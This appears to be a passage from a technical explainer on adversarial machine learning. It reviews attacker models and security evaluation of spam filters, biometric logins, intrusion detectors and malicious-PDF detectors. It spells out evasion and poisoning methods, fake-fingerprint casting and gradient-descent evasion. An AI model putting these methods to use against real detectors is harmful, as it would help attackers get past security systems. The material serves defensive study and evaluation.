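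If the detector gives each new input a fixed weight of 1/n, each attack input moves the centre by r/n. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 inputs to move it by five times r. Nelson and Joseph had earlier reached a much more encouraging result by assuming that the detector never discards data. The centre becomes harder to move as the data accumulate, so the same shift would take about 147,000 inputs. But a detector that keeps all its data also adapts poorly when normal traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov show that a detector with a limited memory can still be safe if the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic, or if the operator doesn't tolerate many false alarms. Under suitable limits, the distance the attacker can move the centre has a strict upper bound, however many inputs she sends.

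The Cagliari team took from this framework the idea of expressing the attacker's goal as a quantity to optimise, and they credit Laskov and Kloft for it. They added a more detailed list of entries, including class proportions and the separate parts of the attacker's knowledge, and a way to use the list with classifiers that nobody can analyse mathematically, but in doing so they gave up the guarantee. Kloft and Laskov believe that experiments can't establish security at all, because security concerns what could happen, not what happens on average. Biggio and colleagues accept that their results depend on the data they use, but reply that a proof requires a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very hard to develop for a real application.

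The form also includes the axes of the Berkeley taxonomy, with violation and specificity under the goal and influence under capability. The taxonomy had no axis for knowledge. Different attacks can have the same classification in the taxonomy. In the phishing example, the attacker who only edits her page and the one who breaks into an old website are both carrying out indiscriminate exploratory integrity attacks.

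Researchers still use the three headings. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe the best-known attacks on AI systems in terms of the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, distinguish attackers by what information they have, how many queries and how much computing power they can use, and what changes they may make. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now separates threats to predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from threats to generative AI.

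### Are the permitted changes realistic?

Researchers agree much less about what to write under each heading. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised papers that propose defences for deep networks on security grounds. They found much the same rules in well over fifty of these papers. The attacker receives an input chosen at random, usually an image, and may alter it only by a small amount, measured as a mathematical distance from the original. Many of the papers justify the limit by saying that a person shouldn't notice the change.

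Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture heavily because the viewers don't mind. A spammer who needs to deliver an advertisement can build the image from scratch. Someone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera.

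Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker would bother to fool the classifier in this way. Researchers often motivate their work with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. She could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Other researchers had designed glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, but at a guarded entrance an impostor would do better with a good mask that also fooled the guard. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a similar doubt about how well the usual assumptions fit deployed vision systems, and points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

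Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection from this criticism. They say that limiting the number of changes had a realistic justification in spam filtering. They also agree with Biggio and Roli that the papers they criticise had mostly developed without close connections to that earlier work.

But some of their points apply to the Cagliari form too. Φ(Dᴄ) describes alterations to existing samples, which suits a reworded email better than a spam image made from scratch. A designer can define Φ broadly enough to include such images, but only after thinking of them. Gilmer and colleagues also want the designer to state who moves first and whether the contest repeats, but the form has no entry for either. This matters because a defender who sees the attacker's method before building the classifier has a large advantage.

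### Do real attackers know this much?

Other critics think researchers give the attacker too much knowledge and access. Apruzzese and colleagues put this view in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". The gradient measures how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each feature, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective changes. She needs the trained parameters to compute it exactly. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

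The case that gradient-based attacks are impractical seems especially strong for intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons. Outsiders can't see the deployed model's gradients, these systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another so tightly that an attacker can't change them at will. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple changes that the attacker makes without knowing or querying the model.

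Kloft and Laskov had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about their traffic detector. They thought an attacker could get a good approximation of the model fairly easily by eavesdropping on the protected application's traffic, which would give her roughly the same harmless data the model learned from. So they assumed that she knows the trained model exactly. Whether she can eavesdrop depends on the network, but if she can, hiding the model's gradients doesn't prevent her from training a surrogate and computing its gradients.

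Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruiting them through social media, online communities and personal contacts. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including some about whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs or see the model's outputs.

They studied six kinds of attack, including poisoning and evasion, and found that the conditions for each occur in practice. However, researchers often overstated the attacker's capability, assuming that she could alter an impractically large share of the training data in poisoning studies or submit an impractically large number of queries in studies of black-box evasion. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not access it at all.

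The survey shows what access people believe outsiders have, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may be more exposed than the answers suggest. They also note that some attacks work with little access, so companies can't dismiss the threat.

### What a worst case is for

Biggio and Roli use perfect-knowledge attacks to find out how badly a classifier could fail, not to predict what attackers will do. They want designers to test competing systems under the same worst-case assumptions. A classifier may survive a weak attack only because the attack didn't suit it. They give the example of a detector for malicious PDF files that seemed almost impossible to evade until researchers attacked it with a method suited to its type of classifier.

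Gradients similarly help the designer find weaknesses quickly, but an attacker may find the same weaknesses in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, and describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. She follows much the same strategy as a gradient-based attacker, but can expect to need more attempts because she has no gradient to direct her search to the places where a change matters most.

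This is a good answer to the complaint that the attacker knows too much, but it doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues. An attacker who knows every parameter but may only make invisible changes is not a worst case, because a real attacker with less knowledge and more freedom could do more damage. In the phishing example, the detector withstood a fully informed attacker who could only edit her page, and she could break it only with a capability that the designer had left out.

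A worst-case result is also a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes most defences against gradient-based attacks as expensive and of little benefit to intrusion detection. Grosse and colleagues would like the description of the attacker to include her costs, since she will attack only if she expects to gain more than she spends. The Cagliari form has no entry for cost. A limit on the number of changed features is a rough substitute, but it treats every change alike, although breaking into a website takes far more effort than adding a link.

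The two kinds of assumption can be used together, and Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier at several levels of attacker knowledge. The maker of the phishing detector could start by simulating an attacker who knows all the weights and can use other people's websites. If the detector fails only when the attacker knows the weights, moving it from the browser to the company's own servers might be enough, provided that it performs well in a second simulation with the weights hidden and a realistic limit on queries.

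## Simulating the attack and measuring the damage

After describing the attacker, the designer simulates the data that such an attacker would produce and measures how badly the classifier does on them. Biggio and colleagues use nearly the same test as usual, differing mainly in that some of the examples are simulated attacks.

### A filter with five words

For a simple spam filter, the designer can work out the best attack by hand. Suppose the filter looks for only five words, has a bias of −1, and blocks any email with a score of zero or more. A spammer wants to send an email that contains three of the words.

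| Word | Weight | In the email? |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 3 | Yes |
| click | 1 | Yes |
| free | 0.5 | Yes |
| meeting | −0.5 | No |
| thesis | −1 | No |

The email scores 3 + 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the filter blocks it. As before, the spammer knows all the weights and can disguise or add up to n_max words. If x is the original email and x′ the altered one, her task is to

minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

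The term |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| is 1 if she has changed word i and 0 if she hasn't, so the second sum counts her changes.

This problem is easy to solve because the score is a sum. Changing a word always moves the score by the size of that word's weight, whatever else the email contains. The spammer therefore goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. She disguises a word if it is present and has a positive weight, adds it if it is absent and has a negative weight, and otherwise skips it. She stops after n_max changes.

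In the example, she first disguises "prize", which lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5, but the filter still catches the email. "Click" and "thesis" come next. Their weights are equal in size, so disguising "click" or adding "thesis" lowers the score to −0.5 either way, and the email reaches the inbox. She keeps going if she can make more changes, because a lower score would also get the email past a stricter threshold. After five changes the score is −2.5, the lowest this filter can give.

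### A model of data under attack

A real inbox also contains mail that the spammer never touched, and other attackers may alter the training data instead of the test data. To cover all these cases, Biggio and colleagues add a variable A to the usual description of the data. A is true (T) for a sample that the attacker has manipulated and false (F) for any other. With Y for the class and X for the features, the model is

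p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

The designer can fill in each factor from the description of the attacker's capability. The class proportions, p(Y), change if the attacker sends more spam. The share of each class that she controls is p(A = T | Y), and p(X | Y, A = T) describes what her samples look like. The designer builds one such model for the training data and another for the test data. An evasion attack changes only the test model, and a poisoning attack usually changes only the training model.

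Within each class, the data are a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) p(A = F | Y)

Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption for the untouched samples. They also outline how the designer can let the distribution of these samples drift over time, or replace A with several variables to represent simultaneous attacks, such as a fake finger and a fake face.

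Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of reworded spam, so the designer simulates attack samples and uses those instead. In the spam example, the designer applies the rule for changing words to every spam email in the test set. For other applications, the designer has to find a suitable technique, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure offers only general guidance on this.

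The designer then splits the original data into a training set and a test set in the usual way, and builds a new version of whichever set the attack affects. To build a set of n samples, a short algorithm repeats these steps n times:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a (manipulated or not) from p(A | Y = y).
3. Draw a feature vector x from p(X | Y = y, A = a). If there is no formula for this distribution, pick a sample at random from the matching collection and put it back afterwards.
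4. Add x, with its label y, to the set.

Suppose the designer wants 1,000 test emails, 60% of mail is spam, and the spammer controls half of the spam. The algorithm will produce about 400 legitimate emails, 300 ordinary spam emails and 300 reworded ones. If the designer started with several splits, as in cross-validation, they repeat the process for each split and average the results.

Drawing more samples doesn't make the attack more varied. If the simulation turns each spam email into one reworded version, 500 spam emails give at most 500 different attack samples, and a larger set will only repeat them. Some poisoning attacks require the samples to be generated in a different order, because the attacker chooses each new sample based on those already in the training set. For these, the designer first draws all the classes and values of a, then adds the untouched samples, and finally the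 attack samples one at a time.

Biggio and colleagues expect the results to be about as statistically reliable as those of cross-validation and bootstrapping, since their algorithm builds on these methods. This reliability concerns only error from random sampling. If real attacks differ from the simulated ones, drawing more samples doesn't correct the resulting error.

### The security evaluation curve

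The designer rarely knows how strong an attack will be, so Biggio and colleagues repeat the test with increasingly strong attacks and plot the classifier's performance against attack strength. This plot is the security evaluation curve. For the spam filter, the strength is n_max, the number of words the spammer may change. For a poisoning attack, it is the share of the training data that comes from the attacker. The value at zero strength is the result of an ordinary test.

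Suppose the test set for the five-word filter contains four spam emails, and the spammer changes each one as effectively as possible.

| Words in the email | Score | After one change | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize, click, free | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| prize, click | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| prize, thesis | 1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| click, free | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Share blocked | 100% | 50% | 0% |

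Another filter might also block all four emails at first and still block three after two changes. The two filters would score the same on an ordinary test, but their curves separate as soon as the attack begins. Curves can also cross, and then the better choice depends on how strong an attack the designer expects.

The share of spam blocked also depends on the threshold. To compare filters without settling on one threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate TP (the share of spam blocked) against the false positive rate FP (the share of legitimate mail blocked) for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under it measures how well the filter separates the two classes. Since Biggio and colleagues consider only thresholds that misplace at most a tenth of legitimate mail, they count the area only up to that point:

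AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

The highest possible value is 0.1, for a filter that blocks all spam without blocking any legitimate mail. If a filter blocks 80% of spam at false positive rates up to 5% and 90% between 5% and 10%, its AUC10% is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.085. A filter that decides at random blocks spam and legitimate mail at the same rate, so its AUC10% is 0.005.

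An attack can push the value below 0.005, even to zero. At zero, the filter can't catch any spam without also blocking more than a tenth of the legitimate mail. It does worse than guessing because it rates the altered spam as more legitimate than some of the legitimate mail.

The spammer in this experiment doesn't alter legitimate emails, so each threshold blocks the same share of them as before the attack. Any fall in AUC10% therefore comes from more spam getting through.

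### Software for running the tests

The Cagliari group has released software for this kind of evaluation, including an early library, AdversariaLib, and a later one, SecML. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues described SecML, a free Python library, in *secml* (2019). It can run evasion attacks on deep networks and other classifiers, and poisoning attacks on several kinds of learning algorithm. It can also compute security evaluation curves.

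To set up an evasion attack in SecML, the user enters the largest change the attacker may make, how to measure its size, the lowest and highest allowed feature values, and the class the attacker wants the classifier to output, if any. These settings cover much of the attacker's capability and goal, but the user has to choose realistic values. SecML can also run attacks from the Foolbox and CleverHans libraries.

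The SecML library is still available but dated. Its documentation describes it as an alpha version, meaning an early test release, and lists support for Python 3.6 to 3.8. The link to CleverHans doesn't work with Python 3.8 or later. As of March 2025, the last change to the code was on 24 January that year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *SecML*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software. Anyone testing deep networks can also use SecML-Torch, a separate library designed for them.

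### Choosing among eight spam filters

Biggio and colleagues tried out their procedure on a spam filter, a biometric login system and a network intrusion detector. They set up the three simulations as follows:

| | Spam filter | Biometric login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the attacker alters | Test data | Test data | Training data |
| Class proportions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Attack packets make up a share p_max of the training data |
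| Samples she manipulates | All spam | All impostor attempts | All the packets she adds |
| Attack samples | Spam with up to n_max words changed | Impostor scores, with one replaced by a genuine user's | Copies of the hostile test packets |
| Attack strength | n_max | One level only: a perfect fake | p_max, from 0 to 0.5 |

For the spam experiment, they imagined a designer choosing between two learning algorithms and deciding how many words to use. Both algorithms give every word a weight. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses weights that leave the widest possible gap between spam and legitimate mail, while logistic regression chooses weights to fit the probability that an email is spam. The team built eight filters by training each algorithm on the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words that were most informative about an email's class.

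The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam messages. The team trained the filters on the first 10,000 messages by date and tested them on the next 10,000. The test mail was newer than the training mail, as it would be in real use, so even the result without an attack reflected some ordinary drift in email over time.

The eight filters performed almost equally without an attack, and all of them fell to an AUC10% of zero after 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the others at every attack strength.

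Logistic regression with 20,000 words is the better choice according to the security evaluation, and it is no less accurate on unaltered mail. A designer who looked only at the ordinary test might well have chosen a filter with 1,000 words, since it is smaller and faster. Spreading the weights more evenly over many words may have helped, because each change then has less effect. But the number of words can't be the only reason, since the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse.

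The figure of 30 to 50 words is harder to interpret. It applies to a spammer who knows every weight, and one who has to guess would need more changes. Biggio and colleagues also altered the rows of ones and zeros instead of the emails themselves, so they didn't check whether the altered messages would still work as advertisements. The simulation counts 40 changes the same way whether they add harmless words to the end of an advertisement, which is easy, or disguise words in the middle of it, which could make it unreadable.

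The team used a single split of the data for this experiment, so the results don't show how much the curves would vary with other emails. This matters little for the best filter, which led at every attack strength, but it makes the smaller differences among the other seven filters less reliable.

### Faking one of two biometric traits

The biometric experiment tests whether a login system that checks both a fingerprint and a face is safe from an impostor who fakes only one. People commonly believed that such systems were safer than systems that check only one trait, because they thought an impostor would have to fake both.

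A user of this system claims an identity and presents a finger and a face. One program, called a matcher, compares the finger with the stored fingerprint of the person the user claims to be, and another compares the faces. Each returns a score, which is higher the better the match. The system then accepts the user if

p(x_fing, x_face | genuine) / p(x_fing, x_face | impostor) ≥ t

where x_fing and x_face are the two scores and t is a threshold. The ratio expresses how much more typical this pair of scores is of genuine users than of impostors.

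Biggio and colleagues assumed, as is usual in biometrics, that the two scores are independent within each class. The ratio is then the product of a ratio for the fingerprint and a ratio for the face, so a very good match on one trait can make up for a poor match on the other. Suppose an impostor's fake finger gets a score 2,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, while her own face gets a score 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product is 2,000/20 = 100, so if t is 50, the system accepts her.

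The team used match scores for 517 people published by NIST. Each person had one genuine score per trait and 516 impostor scores, from comparisons with everybody else. The team used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Making fake fingers and faces would have taken a lot of work, so they assumed that the impostor's fake was perfect and would score exactly as the real trait does. To simulate a fake finger, they took an impostor's pair of scores and replaced the fingerprint score with that of a genuine user. They simulated fake faces the same way.

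They then considered a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and only 0.1% of impostors. Faking a trait doesn't affect genuine users, so the system still accepts 90% of them. The share of impostors accepted rises from 0.1% to 10% with a perfect fake face, and to about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. The fake fingerprint is probably more effective because the fingerprint matcher separates genuine users from impostors better, so a good fingerprint score counts for more in the product.

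The test data contained only about a hundred genuine users, whose scores also served as the fake scores. The 70% figure could therefore easily be off by several percentage points, but that error is small compared with the increase from 0.1%.

Biggio and colleagues conclude that the system is no more secure than either of its matchers alone, but their numbers don't quite support this. A system that checked only fingerprints and accepted 90% of genuine users would, by definition, also accept 90% of perfect fake fingerprints. Adding the face check lowers this to 70%. Adding a fingerprint check to a face-only system helps much more, lowering the acceptance rate for perfect fake faces from 90% to 10%. The second trait therefore improves security, but it doesn't force an impostor to fake both.

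A designer who had added a face camera to stop people with fake fingers would learn from this that the camera isn't enough. The designer could add a check that the finger is alive, or use the share of fakes accepted to choose a stricter threshold, which would turn away more genuine users.

### How good are real fakes?

By assuming a perfect fake, the team avoided having to make any fakes, but they acknowledge that the assumption may be too pessimistic. They had already examined it using actual fakes in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012). They confirmed that an impostor can mislead a two-trait system by faking only one trait, but also found that assuming perfect fakes can overstate the danger and lead designers to make overly cautious choices.

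Akhtar (2012), one of the team's collaborators, gives detailed figures for this kind of experiment in a Cagliari doctoral thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*. To make fake fingerprints, the researchers had willing users press a finger into a mould, then cast copies in silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. For fake faces, they mostly showed the camera a photograph on a laptop screen. Some photographs closely resembled the picture stored in the system. Others were personal photos users had supplied, similar to ones an impostor might find online.

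No available collection had fakes of both traits for the same people, so Akhtar randomly paired one person's finger with another person's face and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table shows how many fakes the system accepted when it combined the scores using the same kind of ratio as in the 2014 experiment, with a threshold that accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors.

| Fake trait | Real fakes accepted | Perfect fakes accepted |
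|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 56% | 92% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 10% | 94% |
| Photo similar to the stored picture | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Personal photo | 0.08% | 0.13% |

The main conclusion of the 2014 experiment still holds for fingerprints, because even silicone copies got in a hundred times as often as ordinary impostors. But assuming perfect fakes overstated the silicone copies' success about ninefold. A designer who simulated only perfect fakes would also have judged both materials equally dangerous. Real thieves would presumably succeed less often than these figures suggest, because few victims would willingly press a finger into a mould.

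Akhtar attributes the gap to flaws in the casts, which don't reproduce all the small ridge details that the matcher compares. A photograph on a screen has no flaws that affect the face matcher in a comparable way, so the assumption works well for faces if the photo is close to the stored picture. With a personal photo, an impostor did no better than with her own face.

The table also shows why the 2014 figures should not be applied to other systems. A perfect fake face raised acceptance from 0.1% to 10% in that experiment, but to at most 0.17% in Akhtar's. The face matcher in Akhtar's system was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so even an excellent face score had little influence on the decision. An impostor's gain from a fake face depends heavily on the matchers, so a designer has to simulate the attack on the actual system.

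Akhtar's results also include an example of an overly cautious rule. Other researchers had proposed combining the scores in a way that takes fakes into account from the start but assumes that successful ones are perfect. In the tests with silicone fingerprints, at the same threshold setting, this rule barely reduced the share of fakes accepted, from 10.0% with the ordinary rule to 9.6%, but raised the share of genuine users rejected from 4.6% to 8.3%. The rejection rate varied widely between runs, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

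Akhtar proposed simulating fakes of varying quality, as an alternative to making real ones or assuming perfect ones. A single number sets the quality, and raising it shifts the simulated scores from resembling those of ordinary impostors to resembling those of genuine users. Doing this step by step gives the designer a full security evaluation curve, whereas the 2014 experiment had only the most extreme point. Akhtar compared the simulated scores with those of real fakes and found they matched fairly well. The designer still has to decide which quality to expect, which requires someone to make and test some fakes.

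### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The third experiment in the 2014 paper concerns the training data of an intrusion detector. Like the traffic detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, it learns what is normal from recent traffic, so an attacker can add to its training data by sending it packets.

The detector describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in its contents, ignoring the order of the bytes. The attacker can therefore shuffle the bytes of a packet she plans to use in a later intrusion and send the shuffled version first. It does no harm, so nobody has a reason to remove it from the training data, but it has the same 256 frequencies as the original. Once the detector has learned from it, the intrusion may look normal.

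The team used a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of normal traffic only. It scores a new packet by a weighted sum of its similarity to packets in the training data, where the similarity of packets x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The designer has to choose γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two packets at a squared distance of 2, the similarity is 0.98 if γ is 0.01, but 0.37 if γ is 0.5. The team compared these two settings.

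They trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets that a web server received on one day in 2006. For testing, they used 20,000 from the following day and 205 hostile packets from known intrusions. They then added poison to the training data until it made up half of the total, measuring AUC10% as its share grew. They stopped at half because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

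Without poison, the detector performed slightly better with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. With only about 1% poison, it performed worse with γ = 0.5, while its performance with γ = 0.01 barely changed until the poison exceeded 30%. Biggio and colleagues explain that with a large γ, the detector's score forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones. An intrusion with the same 256 numbers as a poisoned packet falls on one of these peaks, so the detector scores it as normal. With a small γ, the score varies more smoothly, and a few unusual packets hardly raise it near them.

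Based on an ordinary test, the designer would choose γ = 0.5. Under the security evaluation, γ = 0.01 is the better choice despite being slightly less accurate on clean data, unless the designer can rule out an attacker supplying as much as 1% of the training packets. That would be hard to rule out here, since 1% is only about 200 packets.

The right-hand side of the curve is less trustworthy because the team drew all the poison at random from the 205 hostile packets in the test data. When poison makes up 1% of the training data, the draw already includes roughly 130 different hostile packets, and at 5% it includes nearly all of them. Beyond that, a stronger attack only adds more copies. At 50%, there are 20,000 poison packets, so each of the 205 appears about 98 times on average.

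An attacker could send the same packet repeatedly, and each copy would give it more weight in training. But an operator could discard packets with identical features, which would reduce the 20,000 poison packets to 205, or about 1% of the training data. The case for the smaller γ still holds up reasonably well, because γ = 0.5 already performs worse than γ = 0.01 at about 1% poison. The claim that γ = 0.01 withstands 30% poison is weaker, because the roughly 8,600 poison packets at that level are about 42 copies each of the same 205, and a more varied attack might do more damage.

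Because the attacker copies the test packets, her poison is also tailored to the exact intrusions that the team later uses to test the detector. This is a fair assumption if she is planning her own intrusion. However, the team describes the attack as indiscriminate, and the experiment doesn't show whether the poison would help with other intrusions.

AUC10% hides a further problem. The team set the detector to treat at most 1% of its training packets as abnormal. If 30% of them are poison, the trained threshold must class at least 29 out of every 30 poison packets as normal. Nearly all the matching intrusions would then get through, even with γ = 0.01. AUC10% stays high because it also covers other thresholds, including stricter ones that still separate the intrusions from most legitimate traffic. To switch to a stricter threshold, the operator would have to set it using traffic known to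 be clean, which may be hard to find on a network where an attacker has been adding packets.

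## Attacking nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient

The best attack on the five-word spam filter was easy to find because changing a given word always had the same effect on the score. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. According to Biggio and Roli, people increasingly believed around 2010 that this made nonlinear classifiers harder to evade.

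Strong evidence for it seemed to come from Tübingen. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) described a detector for PDF files that attack the computer of anyone who opens them. A PDF file consists of objects nested inside one another. The detector uses structural paths, the chains of names leading from the top of the file to each item in it. For example, /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when the file opens. The detector has one feature for each of 6,087 paths, equal to 1 if the path occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier is an SVM with the same similarity measure as the intrusion detector, the RBF (radial basis function) kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which makes the SVM nonlinear.

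The detector missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files in an ordinary test. Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade it. They assumed that the attacker knows the trained classifier and can add content to a malicious file, but can't remove any because this might break the attack. In their strongest attempt, they took the legitimate file that the SVM accepted most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. This raised the number of malicious files the SVM missed from 28 to 30. They give the success rate as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.

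The same attack reduced the accuracy of a linear SVM to about 50%. Šrndić and Laskov interpret this as half of the attacks succeeding. But elsewhere in their paper, accuracy also counts legitimate files, which made up half of this test set, and by that definition nearly all the malicious files evaded detection. Either way, the two SVMs behaved very differently. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the nonlinearity must be the reason, but admitted they had no rigorous explanation.

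### One disguise for every file

A natural attack on a linear classifier is to copy the paths of a legitimate file into a malicious one. If the legitimate file has a very low score, the weights of its paths add up to a low total, so adding them will usually lower the malicious file's score considerably.

With an RBF kernel, the score depends on how close the altered file is to each of the support vectors, the training files that the SVM keeps for comparison. The altered file has all the paths of both the legitimate file and the malicious one, so it may not closely resemble either. The attack does not steer the file towards a mixture that this SVM would accept.

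The attack also used the same addition for all 5,000 files, so the experiment showed only that this one addition almost always fails. A malicious file with 100 of the 6,087 paths lacks the other 5,987, which an attacker could add in more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations. Many of these wouldn't give a valid PDF file, but the attacker would still have an enormous choice. Biggio and Roli also consider the attack too simple for a nonlinear classifier.

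Šrndić and Laskov knew that a better search would be difficult. They described the features the SVM really uses as hidden behind a transformation that is mathematically hard to invert. But an attacker can use the gradient to work out which small change to her file would lower the score most, without inverting the transformation.

### Going downhill

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) developed this idea into a general attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among the paper's eight authors. Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers and a closely related family. The new attack works on any classifier with a differentiable discriminant function, which roughly means that its score changes smoothly as the features change. Biggio and colleagues say a 2002 technique by Golland inspired the attack.

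If x⁰ is the original malicious sample, the attacker's task is to

minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The function d measures the distance between two samples. If the attacker has perfect knowledge, ĝ is the target's discriminant function g, and otherwise it is that of a surrogate classifier.

Like the spammer, the attacker keeps lowering the score as far as the limit allows, even after it is low enough to get through. Biggio and Roli later called this a maximum-confidence attack, because it makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

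Going downhill can also lead the sample to a place where there are no training data. The learning algorithm had little reason to give such places any particular score. The score there may be flat and still positive, in which case the attack gets stuck while the classifier still detects the sample. An attacker with a surrogate has a further problem, because the surrogate's score there may differ greatly from the target's. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the sample towards legitimate data:

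minimise F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and falls as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around x, and λ sets how much weight this estimate gets. Setting λ to zero gives the simpler attack.

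The density term makes the sample take a less direct route. The attacker may need more changes to reach the same score, but the target is more likely to accept the resulting sample.

The algorithm starts at x⁰ and repeats three steps until F stops falling noticeably:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current sample and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a distance t in the opposite direction, which is the steepest way down.
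3. If the sample is now more than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the boundary of the permitted region.

Some features, such as word counts, can only be whole numbers, so a gradient step would usually land between two permitted values. The attacker instead chooses the neighbouring permitted sample that best matches the downhill direction.

Even with the density term, the algorithm can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point within reach. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) later examined how well gradient descent works for evading classifiers.

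### Computing the gradient

For a linear classifier, the gradient is simply the list of weights, so it is the same everywhere.

For an SVM, the score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the support vectors, yᵢ is +1 for malicious files and −1 for legitimate ones, αᵢ is a positive weight and b is the bias. With the RBF kernel, the gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

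Each support vector contributes to the gradient a vector along the line between itself and x. A step against the gradient moves x away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, though support vectors very far from x have almost no effect. The attacker can compute the gradient directly from the trained SVM, however complicated its underlying transformation is.

Biggio and colleagues also derived the gradient for a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron k computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through the function S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output neuron does the same with the hidden neurons' results:

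δₖ(x) = S(Σ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ), where the sum runs over the features j

g(x) = S(Σ wₖδₖ(x) + b), where the sum runs over the hidden neurons k

Applying the chain rule gives the slope for feature i:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σ wₖδₖ(x)(1 − δₖ(x))vₖᵢ

The factor g(x)(1 − g(x)) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. So if the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, the score is nearly flat around that file, and each step lowers the score so little that the algorithm may stop almost at once.

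### Two steps with two features

Suppose that an SVM has only two features and two support vectors, a malicious file at (3, 1) and a legitimate one at (5, 3). With γ = 0.5, weights of 1 and a bias of 0.1, the score is

g(x) = exp(−½‖x − (3, 1)‖²) − exp(−½‖x − (5, 3)‖²) + 0.1

Far from both support vectors, the score is about 0.1, so the SVM treats unfamiliar files as malicious. The attacker can raise or lower both features. She moves in steps of length 1.2 and must stay within a straight-line distance of 2 from her starting point.

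Her first file, A, is at (3.5, 1). Its similarity is 0.882 to the malicious support vector and 0.044 to the legitimate one, so it scores 0.94. The gradient is

−0.882 × (0.5, 0) + 0.044 × (−1.5, −2) = (−0.507, −0.088)

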